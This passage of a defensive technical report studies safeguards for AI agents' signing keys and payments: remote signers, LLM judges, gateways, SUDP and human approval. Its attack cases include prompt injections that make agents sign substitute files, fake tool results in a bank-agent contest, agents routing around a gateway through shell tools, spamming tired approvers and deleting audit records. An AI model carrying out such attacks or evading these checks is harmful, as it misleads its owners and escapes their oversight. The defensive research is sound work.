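The judge blocked every attempt to sign the file with the unrelated name, but none in the 60 trials with the plausible name. Sixteen of those 60 trials still ended without a wrong signature, probably because the agent did not follow the injection.

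The judge also appeared to work well against `budget_leak.txt`, with no wrong signatures in 60 trials. But its instructions were to reject names containing words such as "leak", which an attacker can easily avoid. The judge made no real difference when the user's request named no file. Without the judge, gpt-oss signed the wrong file in 19 of 30 trials, compared with 20 of 30 with it.

The judge was a small model running on a consumer graphics card, and a larger one might be harder to fool. But it still wouldn't see the document, so it couldn't tell whether `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` is the contract the user meant.

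### Where the zero came from without a commitment

An owner who asks an agent to process an inbox can't register a hash in advance. Sambrook and Sovio tested this case with the same two models and a substitute file named `appendix_b.txt`. The agents signed it in 56 of 60 trials with the checks off and never signed it with the checks on.

The judge had approved all 132 requests that the signer stopped. The signer stopped them under the rule that a person must approve any request without a commitment. No person took part in the tests, so each request timed out, and the signer treated that as a refusal.

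The test therefore shows that the signer reliably asks for approval and doesn't sign when nobody answers. It didn't measure whether a person would have noticed the wrong document, and someone who approved the request without looking closely would have given the attacker the signature.

### Legitimate tasks and attacks on the session

A signer that refused everything would also score zero, so Sambrook and Sovio gave the three models four legitimate tasks, each with the protection on and off. The models completed all 20 runs in which they requested a signature. In the other four, gpt-oss read the emails but never requested one, whether the protection was on or off.

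The protection was on in only ten of the 20 successes, and in two of those the test software automatically gave the approval a person would normally give. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72% (95% confidence interval), so the test is too small to rule out that the signer would sometimes block legitimate work.

They also attacked the session layer directly, without a language model. They made 20 attempts at each of four attacks:

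- reusing a one-time key
- changing one byte of the session token
- replacing the user's recorded request
- signing more often than the quota allowed

All 80 attacks failed. Fixed checks like these should produce the same result every time, so this is closer to four tests than to 80. In none of the attacks did the runtime use the session key it shares with the signer to write itself a new token with a higher quota.

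### What the checks cost in time

The table shows how long one signature took, not counting the time the agent's own model needed.

| | Software key store | TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks only | About 10 ms | About 350 ms |
| Fixed checks and judge | About 1,070 ms | About 1,410 ms |

Suppose a company wants to sign the 5,000 files of a software release one after another. With a TPM and only the fixed checks, this takes:

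5,000 × 0.35 seconds = 1,750 seconds, or about 29 minutes

The software key store would need 50 seconds for the job. The judge handled only about 0.8 requests a second, so with the judge on, the job would take about an hour and 45 minutes. At the tested quota of 15 signatures per session, it would also need 334 sessions.

The 350 ms figure applies only after the connection to the TPM is open. In a separate load test, a single agent making five requests waited an average of 1.3 seconds for each, which is close to the time Sambrook and Sovio measured for opening a connection and signing once. At that speed, the 5,000 files would take about an hour and 48 minutes.

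When 20 agents shared one TPM, the average wait rose sharply to 31 seconds and 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because the five-minute sessions expired while the agents were waiting. With the software key store, the average for 20 agents was only 168 ms. The judge processed one request at a time, so 20 agents waited almost 24 seconds on average for a signature.

None of these failures produced a wrong signature, but an agent that can't get a signature can't finish its work. Sambrook and Sovio intend the design for occasional, valuable signatures, such as those on contracts and releases. It would be a poor fit for an agent that signs every web request, at least when the signer uses a TPM or the judge.

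### How much the results prove

The 144 trials provide less evidence than 144 independent trials would, because Sambrook and Sovio ran the models at temperature 0. This setting makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, so each model's four runs of a scenario may be almost identical. The researchers calculate with 95% confidence that such attacks succeed at most 2.6% of the time, but this assumes the trials were independent. Counting each combination of scenario and model once leaves 36 trials and raises the limit to 9.6%.

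Neither percentage matters much for the substitution attacks, because a different file has a different hash and the signer will reject it every time if the code is correct. It is harder to predict how the signer would do against other kinds of attack. Every injection in the test tried to get the wrong file signed or to steal the key, and none tried something the rules allow, such as having an approved payment signed twice.

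The registered hash was also always correct. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) examines what happens when it isn't, in a setting where one agent passes a signed list of requirements to another. It reports attacks that changed the list before anyone signed it. In all four model families tested, every violation under this attack that involved a signed list came from a list that was already corrupted. Adding fixed checks removed the unsafe results in the three main families but also refused 11% to 46% of legitimate requests.

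Using SoftHSM instead of a real TPM matters more for key theft than for misuse. Sambrook and Sovio ran their software tests and timing measurements on a real TPM, but they ran the injection attacks on SoftHSM. They argue that the results carry over because the checks don't depend on the device, which seems right for attacks that try to get a wrong signature. But SoftHSM, unlike a TPM, handles the key in ordinary memory, and the study didn't test whether malicious code on the machine could copy it.

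No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. Repeating them would be easy and cheap, because the researchers have shared their code and logs and spent less than 4 dollars on model fees.

### aiAuthZ, a gateway on a separate machine

Similar checks can protect actions that need no signature. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, presents a gateway that decides whether an agent may use a tool. It runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, and it handles a request in five steps:

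1. The user's software adds a tag to each message using HMAC, a function that needs a secret key both to create a tag and to check it. The tag covers the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, a random number and the time.
2. The gateway checks the tag and records who is using the session.
3. When the model calls a tool, the runtime sends the call to the gateway with the ID of the user's latest message.
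4. The gateway checks whether this user may use the tool, whether the file path, web address or recipient is allowed, and whether the call is within the rate limit.
5. The gateway allows or refuses the call. It can also carry out the call itself and add an API key that the agent knows only by name.

This makes aiAuthZ more like the API-key proxy than a remote signer. The gateway has the same secret as the user, so it could forge the user's messages, and a tag can't prove that the user wrote a message to an outsider who doesn't trust the gateway. The user's secret also has to stay off the agent's machine, or a hijacked runtime could write messages in the user's name.

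Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks, running each attack five times per model, although one model completed only four of the attacks. In 44 of the 116 model-attack combinations, the model made the dangerous call at least once. The gateway would have refused the dangerous calls in all 44, but this result was certain, as Kodathala largely acknowledges, because the policy reserved those tools for owners and the attacker counted as a non-owner.

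A smaller test on AgentDojo's banking tasks is closer to the problem of a hijacked agent. The injected instructions run with the real user's authority, so checking the user's identity doesn't help. The gateway's list of known payees and other fixed rules blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, but no attack succeeded against either of the two models tested even without the gateway. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

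The gateway gave no protection when the agent had another way to act. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, and the model used those tools for the sensitive action without ever contacting the gateway. aiAuthZ includes a program that searches a runtime's settings for such tools, and an option to block every network route except the one to the gateway.

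Kodathala reports that a decision adds at most 0.03 ms. That is too short to include a network trip to another machine, so the real delay would be longer.

### Attacks written by outsiders

In a public contest in 2026, people competed for up to $6,500 by trying to make a simulated bank's AI agent send money to the wrong recipient. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models, with and without a program that checks each payment against fixed rules. The test involved no signing key, and it was not independent, because Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check. But the attackers wanted to win, so their attacks are a useful addition to those that designers write for their own systems.

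Three of the contest's levels allowed payments to some recipients and not others. At those levels, the agents paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Very few people came up with the attacks used in those 140 runs, and a single contest session accounted for 67 of them. In 112 of the 140, the attacker had typed a fake tool result saying that the bank had already verified the recipient. This trick had no effect on the check, which depends only on where the money is going and not on the conversation.

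Agents behind the check still made payments in 25,370 runs, all to permitted recipients. Uchibeke didn't assess whether those payments were legitimate. The zero therefore means only that no payment went to a forbidden recipient, and a hijacked agent could still have paid a permitted recipient money that wasn't owed.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports an earlier result from the same contest. Attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the restrictive policy allowed no payments at all, so any working check would have blocked every attempt.

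### A guard that holds a wallet key

The closest parallel to a remote signer is a guard that holds the key to an agent's blockchain wallet. Ghosh (2026) built it in *Proof-Gated Signing* to handle changes that happen after the signer has checked a transaction. Suppose an agent pays a supplier 200 tokens, and the guard's simulation shows that all 200 will arrive. Before the network carries out the payment, the token's owner raises the transfer fee to 60% and collects 120 of the tokens.

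The guard handles this by signing the payment together with a condition, in this case that the supplier must receive at least 200 tokens. The wallet is a smart contract that cancels the whole transaction if the condition isn't met. The guard sets similar conditions on the wallet's balances and on other addresses' permission to withdraw from it.

Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted cases. It prevented harm in 131 of 140 attacks and let through 117 of 120 legitimate transactions. In 50 of the attacks, something changed between the check and the payment. The full guard stopped the attacker from gaining anything in all 50, while a version that only simulated the transaction stopped none of them.

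A language model did worse here too. As a judge, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped 35 of the 60 attacks it reviewed. Showing it the simulation helped with some attacks but hurt with others. In one attack where it hurt, the attacker replaced a contract's code after the check. The judge approved this attack in two of five cases without the simulation but in all five with it, because the contract was still harmless when the guard simulated it.

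In all nine of the guard's failures, the agent made a long series of slightly bad trades. Each loss was small enough to pass, and only the 5,000-dollar session limit stopped the losses, which reached as much as 4,760 dollars.

Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the percentages don't predict how well the guard would hold up against real attackers. An outside audit of the first draft found a flaw that the original tests had missed. The guard counted the amount the agent meant to pay instead of the amount the supplier received, so a token's owner could keep part of a payment without the guard recording a loss.

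## When should a person approve a signature?

A person can often judge whether a refund is justified by looking up the order, but a signer can't. Many designs therefore let the signer request a person's approval before it signs. The signer in Sambrook and Sovio's tests did this whenever it had no registered hash, although nobody was there to answer. An owner has to decide which requests are worth a person's time, and that person needs a reliable way to see what they are approving.

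### Three arrangements

The owner can approve a whole class of actions in advance, approve every action, or approve only those above a threshold. Suppose a shop's agent issues 200 refunds a day, 12 of them for more than 100 dollars, and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one:

| Arrangement | Prompts per day | Time per day | What a hijacked agent can get signed without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
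| Approval in advance | None after the first | None | Anything the approval covers, until it expires |
| Approval of each action | 200 | 67 minutes | Nothing |
| Approval above 100 dollars | 12 | 4 minutes | Any number of refunds of up to 100 dollars |

The signer should also require a person's approval when the total refunds for one order or one day exceed a set limit, because a threshold on each refund, like a cap on each payment, doesn't limit the total.

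For many agents, it makes more sense to ask a person to approve signatures that involve a new recipient, a change of permissions or anything irreversible than to rely on the amount alone. A software release, for example, has no price, but it can harm thousands of users and is hard to undo.

### Mandates and step-up approval

The Agent Authenticator, the design in which the signer takes a service's address from the live connection, combines all three arrangements. Ganesan has a person sign a mandate when the agent registers with a service. Suppose the bakery wants its agent to issue refunds of up to 50 dollars by itself, and up to 200 dollars with approval. A simplified mandate might look like this:

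```
{
  "agent_key": "bakery-support-key",
  "minimum_level": "AL2",
  "services": ["pay.example"],
  "actions": ["read_orders", "refund_up_to_50", "refund_up_to_200"],
  "ask_first": ["refund_up_to_200"],
  "may_delegate": false,
  "expires": "2026-12-31"
}
```

The signer shows the owner a plain-language version of the mandate, on the same computer or on a phone, and the owner signs the mandate's hash with a passkey. The hash replaces the random challenge that a passkey normally signs for a website, so existing passkeys work without changes.

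The agent can now read orders and issue small refunds without asking. A larger refund needs step-up approval, which means an additional check for one riskier action. For a 120-dollar refund, it works like this:

1. The agent requests the refund, and the payment service sends a challenge.
2. The signer finds the action in the mandate's `ask_first` list.
3. It sends a summary of this refund to the owner's phone.
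4. The owner's passkey signs the hash of the AgentData record, which contains the action, the challenge and the counter.
5. The signer signs the record and attaches the owner's signature.
6. The payment service checks both signatures against the mandate.

The challenge works only once, so nobody can reuse the approval for a second refund. Because the service checks the owner's signature itself, an attacker who takes over the signer still can't forge an approval. But they could sign any number of 50-dollar refunds, which need only the signer.

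A mandate can also let an agent delegate part of its work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent gets its own mandate, which can't allow any service, action or date that the first agent's mandate doesn't. A sub-agent that only summarizes web pages then couldn't request refunds.

Ganesan expects step-up approval to stop attacks like Shai-Hulud, the worm that published itself in its victims' packages, because a maintainer would have to approve each release. The design has not been built, so his expectation is untested. He seems right about releases that nobody expected. But if the worm waited for a genuine release and added its code to it, the prompt would show the package and version the maintainer was expecting, and they would probably approve it.

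### SUDP: an approval that unlocks the secret

In Ganesan's design, the signer is always able to use the agent's key, and rules determine when it must first get a person's approval. In *SUDP*, which Yu and colleagues published in April 2026 and have since revised, the component that stores the secret can't decrypt it until a person approves an operation.

The protocol has three roles. The requester is the agent and everything the model's output can influence. The authorizer is usually a person with a passkey. The custodian stores and uses the secret, as a signer does, but it can also handle API keys.

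The custodian encrypts its secrets with a key *K*. It stores *K* only after encrypting it with another key, *W*, which it doesn't keep. The authorizer's passkey can recompute *W* when needed, using a passkey feature called the PRF extension. Someone who copies the custodian's disk therefore gets only encrypted data.

The person approves a *canonical operation*, a description with exactly one valid encoding, so that the person's device and the custodian compute the same hash from it. For the bakery's 120-dollar refund, the operation *o* might be:

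```
{
  "act": {
    "type": "use",
    "target": "bakery-refund-key",
    "scope": {
      "service": "pay.example",
      "order": "B-8830",
      "amount": 120,
      "currency": "USD",
      "message_hash": "D120",
      "request_id": "r-907"
    }
  },
  "bind": { "redeemer": "bakery-custodian" },
  "valid": { "expiry": 1790000300, "multiplicity": 1 }
}
```

The `act` part states which secret to use and for what. For a signing key, Yu and colleagues require `act` to specify the exact message and the service it is for, and to prevent reuse elsewhere. `bind` names the custodian that may carry out the operation, and `valid` sets the expiry time and how many times the custodian may do it, in this case once.

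The refund then takes six steps:

1. The agent proposes *o*.
2. The custodian generates a random value *r*, which works once and expires within minutes, and sends *o* and *r* to the authorizer's device.
3. The device displays *o*. If the person approves, the passkey signs β = H(*label* ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where ‖ means joining the values together and *label* is a fixed text that marks the signature's purpose. The same touch produces *W*.
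4. The device sends the custodian a *grant*, which contains *o*, *r*, the signature and *W*.
5. The custodian marks *r* as used, checks the expiry time, recomputes β from the *o* it received, and verifies the signature.
6. It uses *W* to decrypt *K* and the secret, carries out the operation, and gives the agent only the result.

Suppose an attacker changes 120 to 1,200 after the approval. This changes H(*o*), so the custodian computes a different β and the signature check fails. Resending the original grant also fails, because the custodian has already used up *r*.

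The grant must stay secret on its way to the custodian because it contains *W*. If the person's phone can't reach the custodian directly, the agent can carry the grant in encrypted form. But the phone must have the custodian's genuine public key. If a hijacked agent substituted its own key, it could read *W* and, with a copy of the custodian's disk, decrypt everything.

### SUDP's seven properties

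Yu and colleagues define seven properties for a system of this kind:

| Property | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation traces back to an approval by the authorizer |
| Operation binding | Approval of one operation can't set off a different one |
| Use boundedness | The custodian stays within the approved number of uses and time limit |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | A hijacked agent can't get the secret |
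| Confidentiality under storage breach | Someone who copies the custodian's stored data can't get the secret |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Someone who reads the custodian's memory while it works can't get the secret |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period is useless in any other |

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, SUDP provably has all of these properties except protection of the custodian's memory, which requires running the custodian in a TEE. Forward secrecy also depends on the service cancelling old secrets whenever the owner replaces them. SUDP's team has not yet checked the proofs with an automated tool.

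In step 6, the custodian decrypts its whole store into memory before it picks out the secret it needs. An attacker inside the custodian could therefore wait for someone to approve a harmless operation and then copy every secret in the store.

The proofs also don't show that an approval is sensible. A person can sign a standing grant, which allows any number of uses until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox. "Use boundedness" still holds, because the custodian stays within the limits the person signed, however loose. A standing grant also seems to require the custodian to keep *W* until the grant expires, which gives an attacker much longer to steal it.

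The protocol itself is fast. In the team's test, a call through SUDP took 1.21 ms, 0.76 ms more than the same call with a bearer secret. Software simulated the passkey, and all the components ran on one machine. The measurement therefore excludes network delay and the person's approval time, which will usually be at least several seconds.

Yu and colleagues also compare SUDP with nine other systems and the ordinary use of bearer tokens. SUDP gets full marks for six of the seven properties, while no other system gets full marks for operation binding, use boundedness or forward secrecy. But they wrote the definitions, chose the systems and did the rating themselves, from public documentation and without testing anything. They say that the table isn't a general security ranking and that a cross may just mean that a system has a different purpose. SAGA, for example, gets crosses for all four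 confidentiality properties, although its main job is to control which agents may contact one another.

The table is still useful for showing what SUDP adds, which is a person's signature on one exact operation. It has a column for whether a system works with any agent software, where SUDP does well, but none for how often a person has to respond or what equipment they need. SUDP needs a passkey that supports the PRF extension, and not all passkeys do.

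### The Bybit theft

SUDP's proofs assume that the authorizer's device displays the operation completely and accurately. If the device shows a different operation, the person signs something they never saw, and every later check still succeeds.

This happened to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI (2025) blames North Korea for the theft, which it estimates at about $1.5 billion. The case didn't involve an AI agent, and the attackers didn't need to steal a key. The money was in a wallet that required three people's signatures, and the attackers got all three signatures.

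Bybit's signers used a website run by Safe, a company that makes wallet software. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), Safe and the security firm Mandiant found that the attackers broke into a Safe developer's laptop on February 4. From there, they hijacked the developer's cloud sessions to bypass multi-factor authentication, then changed the code of Safe's website.

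*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the new code did. It did not affect other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code saved a copy of the transaction, sent a different one to the signer's wallet for signing, and then put the original back on the page. The website probably showed an ordinary transfer throughout.

The transaction they actually signed called a function named `transfer` in the attackers' contract, with an amount of zero. It used `delegatecall`, which lets another contract's code change the wallet's own data. The function replaced the address of the program the wallet runs with the address of the attackers' program, which could send them everything in the wallet. A rule requiring extra approval above a certain amount would not have caught this, because the transaction itself moved no money.

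The signers' hardware wallets gave them a second chance to notice, because the devices have their own screens, which Safe's website couldn't change. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last of the three to sign, said he hadn't checked the transaction on his device, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

Checking the transaction might not have been enough, because even wallets that can display it field by field would have shown the important part as a long string of letters and digits. Other wallets can't display the fields, so the user has to sign blind. The visible difference was the type of operation, but Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had made a genuine transfer of the same type in January.

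Two forensic investigations, by Sygnia and Verichains, traced the altered signing page in the Bybit theft to Safe, DL News reports, so three approvers with clean laptops would still have seen the same false page. Early accounts had placed the fault closer to Bybit. Four days after the theft, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed malware that had altered the page, along with hardware wallets that don't show the full meaning of a transaction. The point about hardware wallets still stands.

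Extra approvers add little if they all rely on one display. At least one of them should check the request with separate software. The signer should also build the approval text from the exact fields it will sign. If the signer shows the agent's explanation instead, a hijacked agent can write "Correction requested by accounting" above a payment to the attacker.

A person who can't read a request has reason to refuse it, and requests are easier to read if the signer accepts only a few simple kinds. Rivas and colleagues say that a contract limited to ordinary transfers would have given Bybit's signers requests they could read. They add that an automatic check against fixed policies might also have prevented the theft.

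### Ledger's Agent Stack

Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, launched a set of tools for AI agents in July 2026. The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) reports that agents can read balances and prepare transactions, but a person has to approve sensitive ones on a physical device. The device stores the key and shows the transaction on its own screen.

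If the agent runs on the owner's computer, it prepares a transaction and the owner confirms it on the connected device. For an agent on a remote server, Ledger offers an approval queue called Agent Intent. The agent might prepare a $200 Bitcoin purchase every Friday and leave it in the queue until the owner has time to review it. In July the queue was available only on request. By November Ledger had published instructions for it, but still described the tools as in early development.

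A queue is more convenient than SUDP's limit of a few minutes for approval, but a price or an account balance may change while a request waits. The signer should either let old requests expire or show the owner an updated version to approve.

Companies can set rules for which signatures need a person's approval. Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) describes a system in which people use hardware devices to set a policy inside an HSM. The policy can depend on the amount, the recipient or the time of day. The HSM signs requests that meet the policy, and people have to approve the rest.

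Ledger argues that an approval on a phone or laptop isn't secure enough for an important transaction, because malware may be able to change what the screen shows. Ledger sells the alternative, a separate device, but its argument is sound when the agent runs on the laptop used for approval. The argument is weaker for a phone that the agent can't control, and a separate device seems excessive for a $120 refund.

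A hardware screen also doesn't help someone who approves transactions without reading it. Zhou used a Ledger device. SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) says the design prevents an attacker from moving funds even if the agent's software is compromised. That is true only if the owner rejects the attacker's transaction when it appears on the screen.

Some facts can't appear on any device. In one of Ledger's examples, an agent finds the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon and asks the owner to confirm the charge. The screen can show the exact price, but not whether a cheaper flight existed.

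### Approval fatigue

A person who approves many harmless requests may stop reading them. If the shop asked for approval of all 200 refunds a day, its approver would see 73,000 requests a year and might approve an attacker's request out of habit.

Ganesan expects this problem and says user studies are needed to find out whether people review such prompts carefully. Yu and colleagues also list the burden of approvals as an open question. Neither has tested their design with real approvers. At Bybit, signers approved a disastrous transaction even though a fortune was at stake, but they were looking at a false page, and a single case gives no failure rate. Rivas and colleagues think designers should expect people to sign without checking.

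The usual solution is to ask for approval less often. A mandate covers routine actions, and a payload commitment covers content that the owner has already reviewed. Yu and colleagues also let a person approve a list of operations with one signature. In the shop, a 100-dollar threshold reduces the prompts from 73,000 to 4,380 a year, so the approver can spend more time on each.

A mandate reduces the number of prompts, but the remaining decisions can still be hard. These prompts tend to involve content the agent has just written, such as a bug fix, which the owner can approve in a second but may need an hour to review properly. A mandate also replaces many small decisions with one large one, so an owner who accepts a broad mandate without reading it has approved months of requests.

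An attacker can exploit a tired approver too. A hijacked agent can repeat a refused request until someone gives in, or hide it among dozens of ordinary ones. The signer should limit how many prompts an agent can trigger, and stop signing for the rest of the session after an approver refuses a request as suspicious.

An owner could measure how attentive approvers are by occasionally sending them a harmless test request with an obvious error, such as the wrong recipient, and counting how many reject it. If most approve it, the owner should rely on stricter rules instead of more approval prompts.

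### What the signer can record

After a mistake, the owner needs to know who approved what. Ganesan's signer writes a record each time it signs or refuses a request. The record lists the agent, the person whose mandate applied, the action, its target and the result, such as "approved by a person" or "outside the mandate".

The signer links these records in the hash chain described earlier, where each hash covers the new record and the previous hash. An attacker who controls the signer can edit a record and recompute the chain, so the evidence comes from the copies that services receive with each signed message. The signer also regularly registers the latest hash with a transparency service, an outside log that issues receipts.

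There is a gap between these copies. Suppose the last signed message carried *h*₅₇, the hash after record 57, and the signer then refused three suspicious requests, which became records 58 to 60. A refusal sends nothing to the service, so no outside copy of *h*₆₀ exists yet. An attacker could delete all three records and continue from *h*₅₇ without contradicting any outside copy. More frequent registration shortens this gap.

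The signer signs its records with a separate key and replaces that key regularly, which is meant to stop someone who steals the current key from forging records for earlier periods. Even an attacker who makes the signer write false new records can't forge a person's approval, because that requires the person's passkey. The log should therefore store the approver's signature with the exact data it covers. Ledger's article suggests also recording what the screen showed, which would have been valuable after the Bybit theft.

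Many of an agent's actions, such as editing a local file, searching the web or reading a customer's email, never reach the signer because they need no signature. Ganesan lets the program that runs the agent report such actions, but labels those reports separately because they are less trustworthy. A request that uses a forgotten API key also bypasses the signer.

Even when it signs a request, the signer records only its own decision. It may have no information about whether the payment service issued the refund or returned an error, and it has no record of why the agent made the request.
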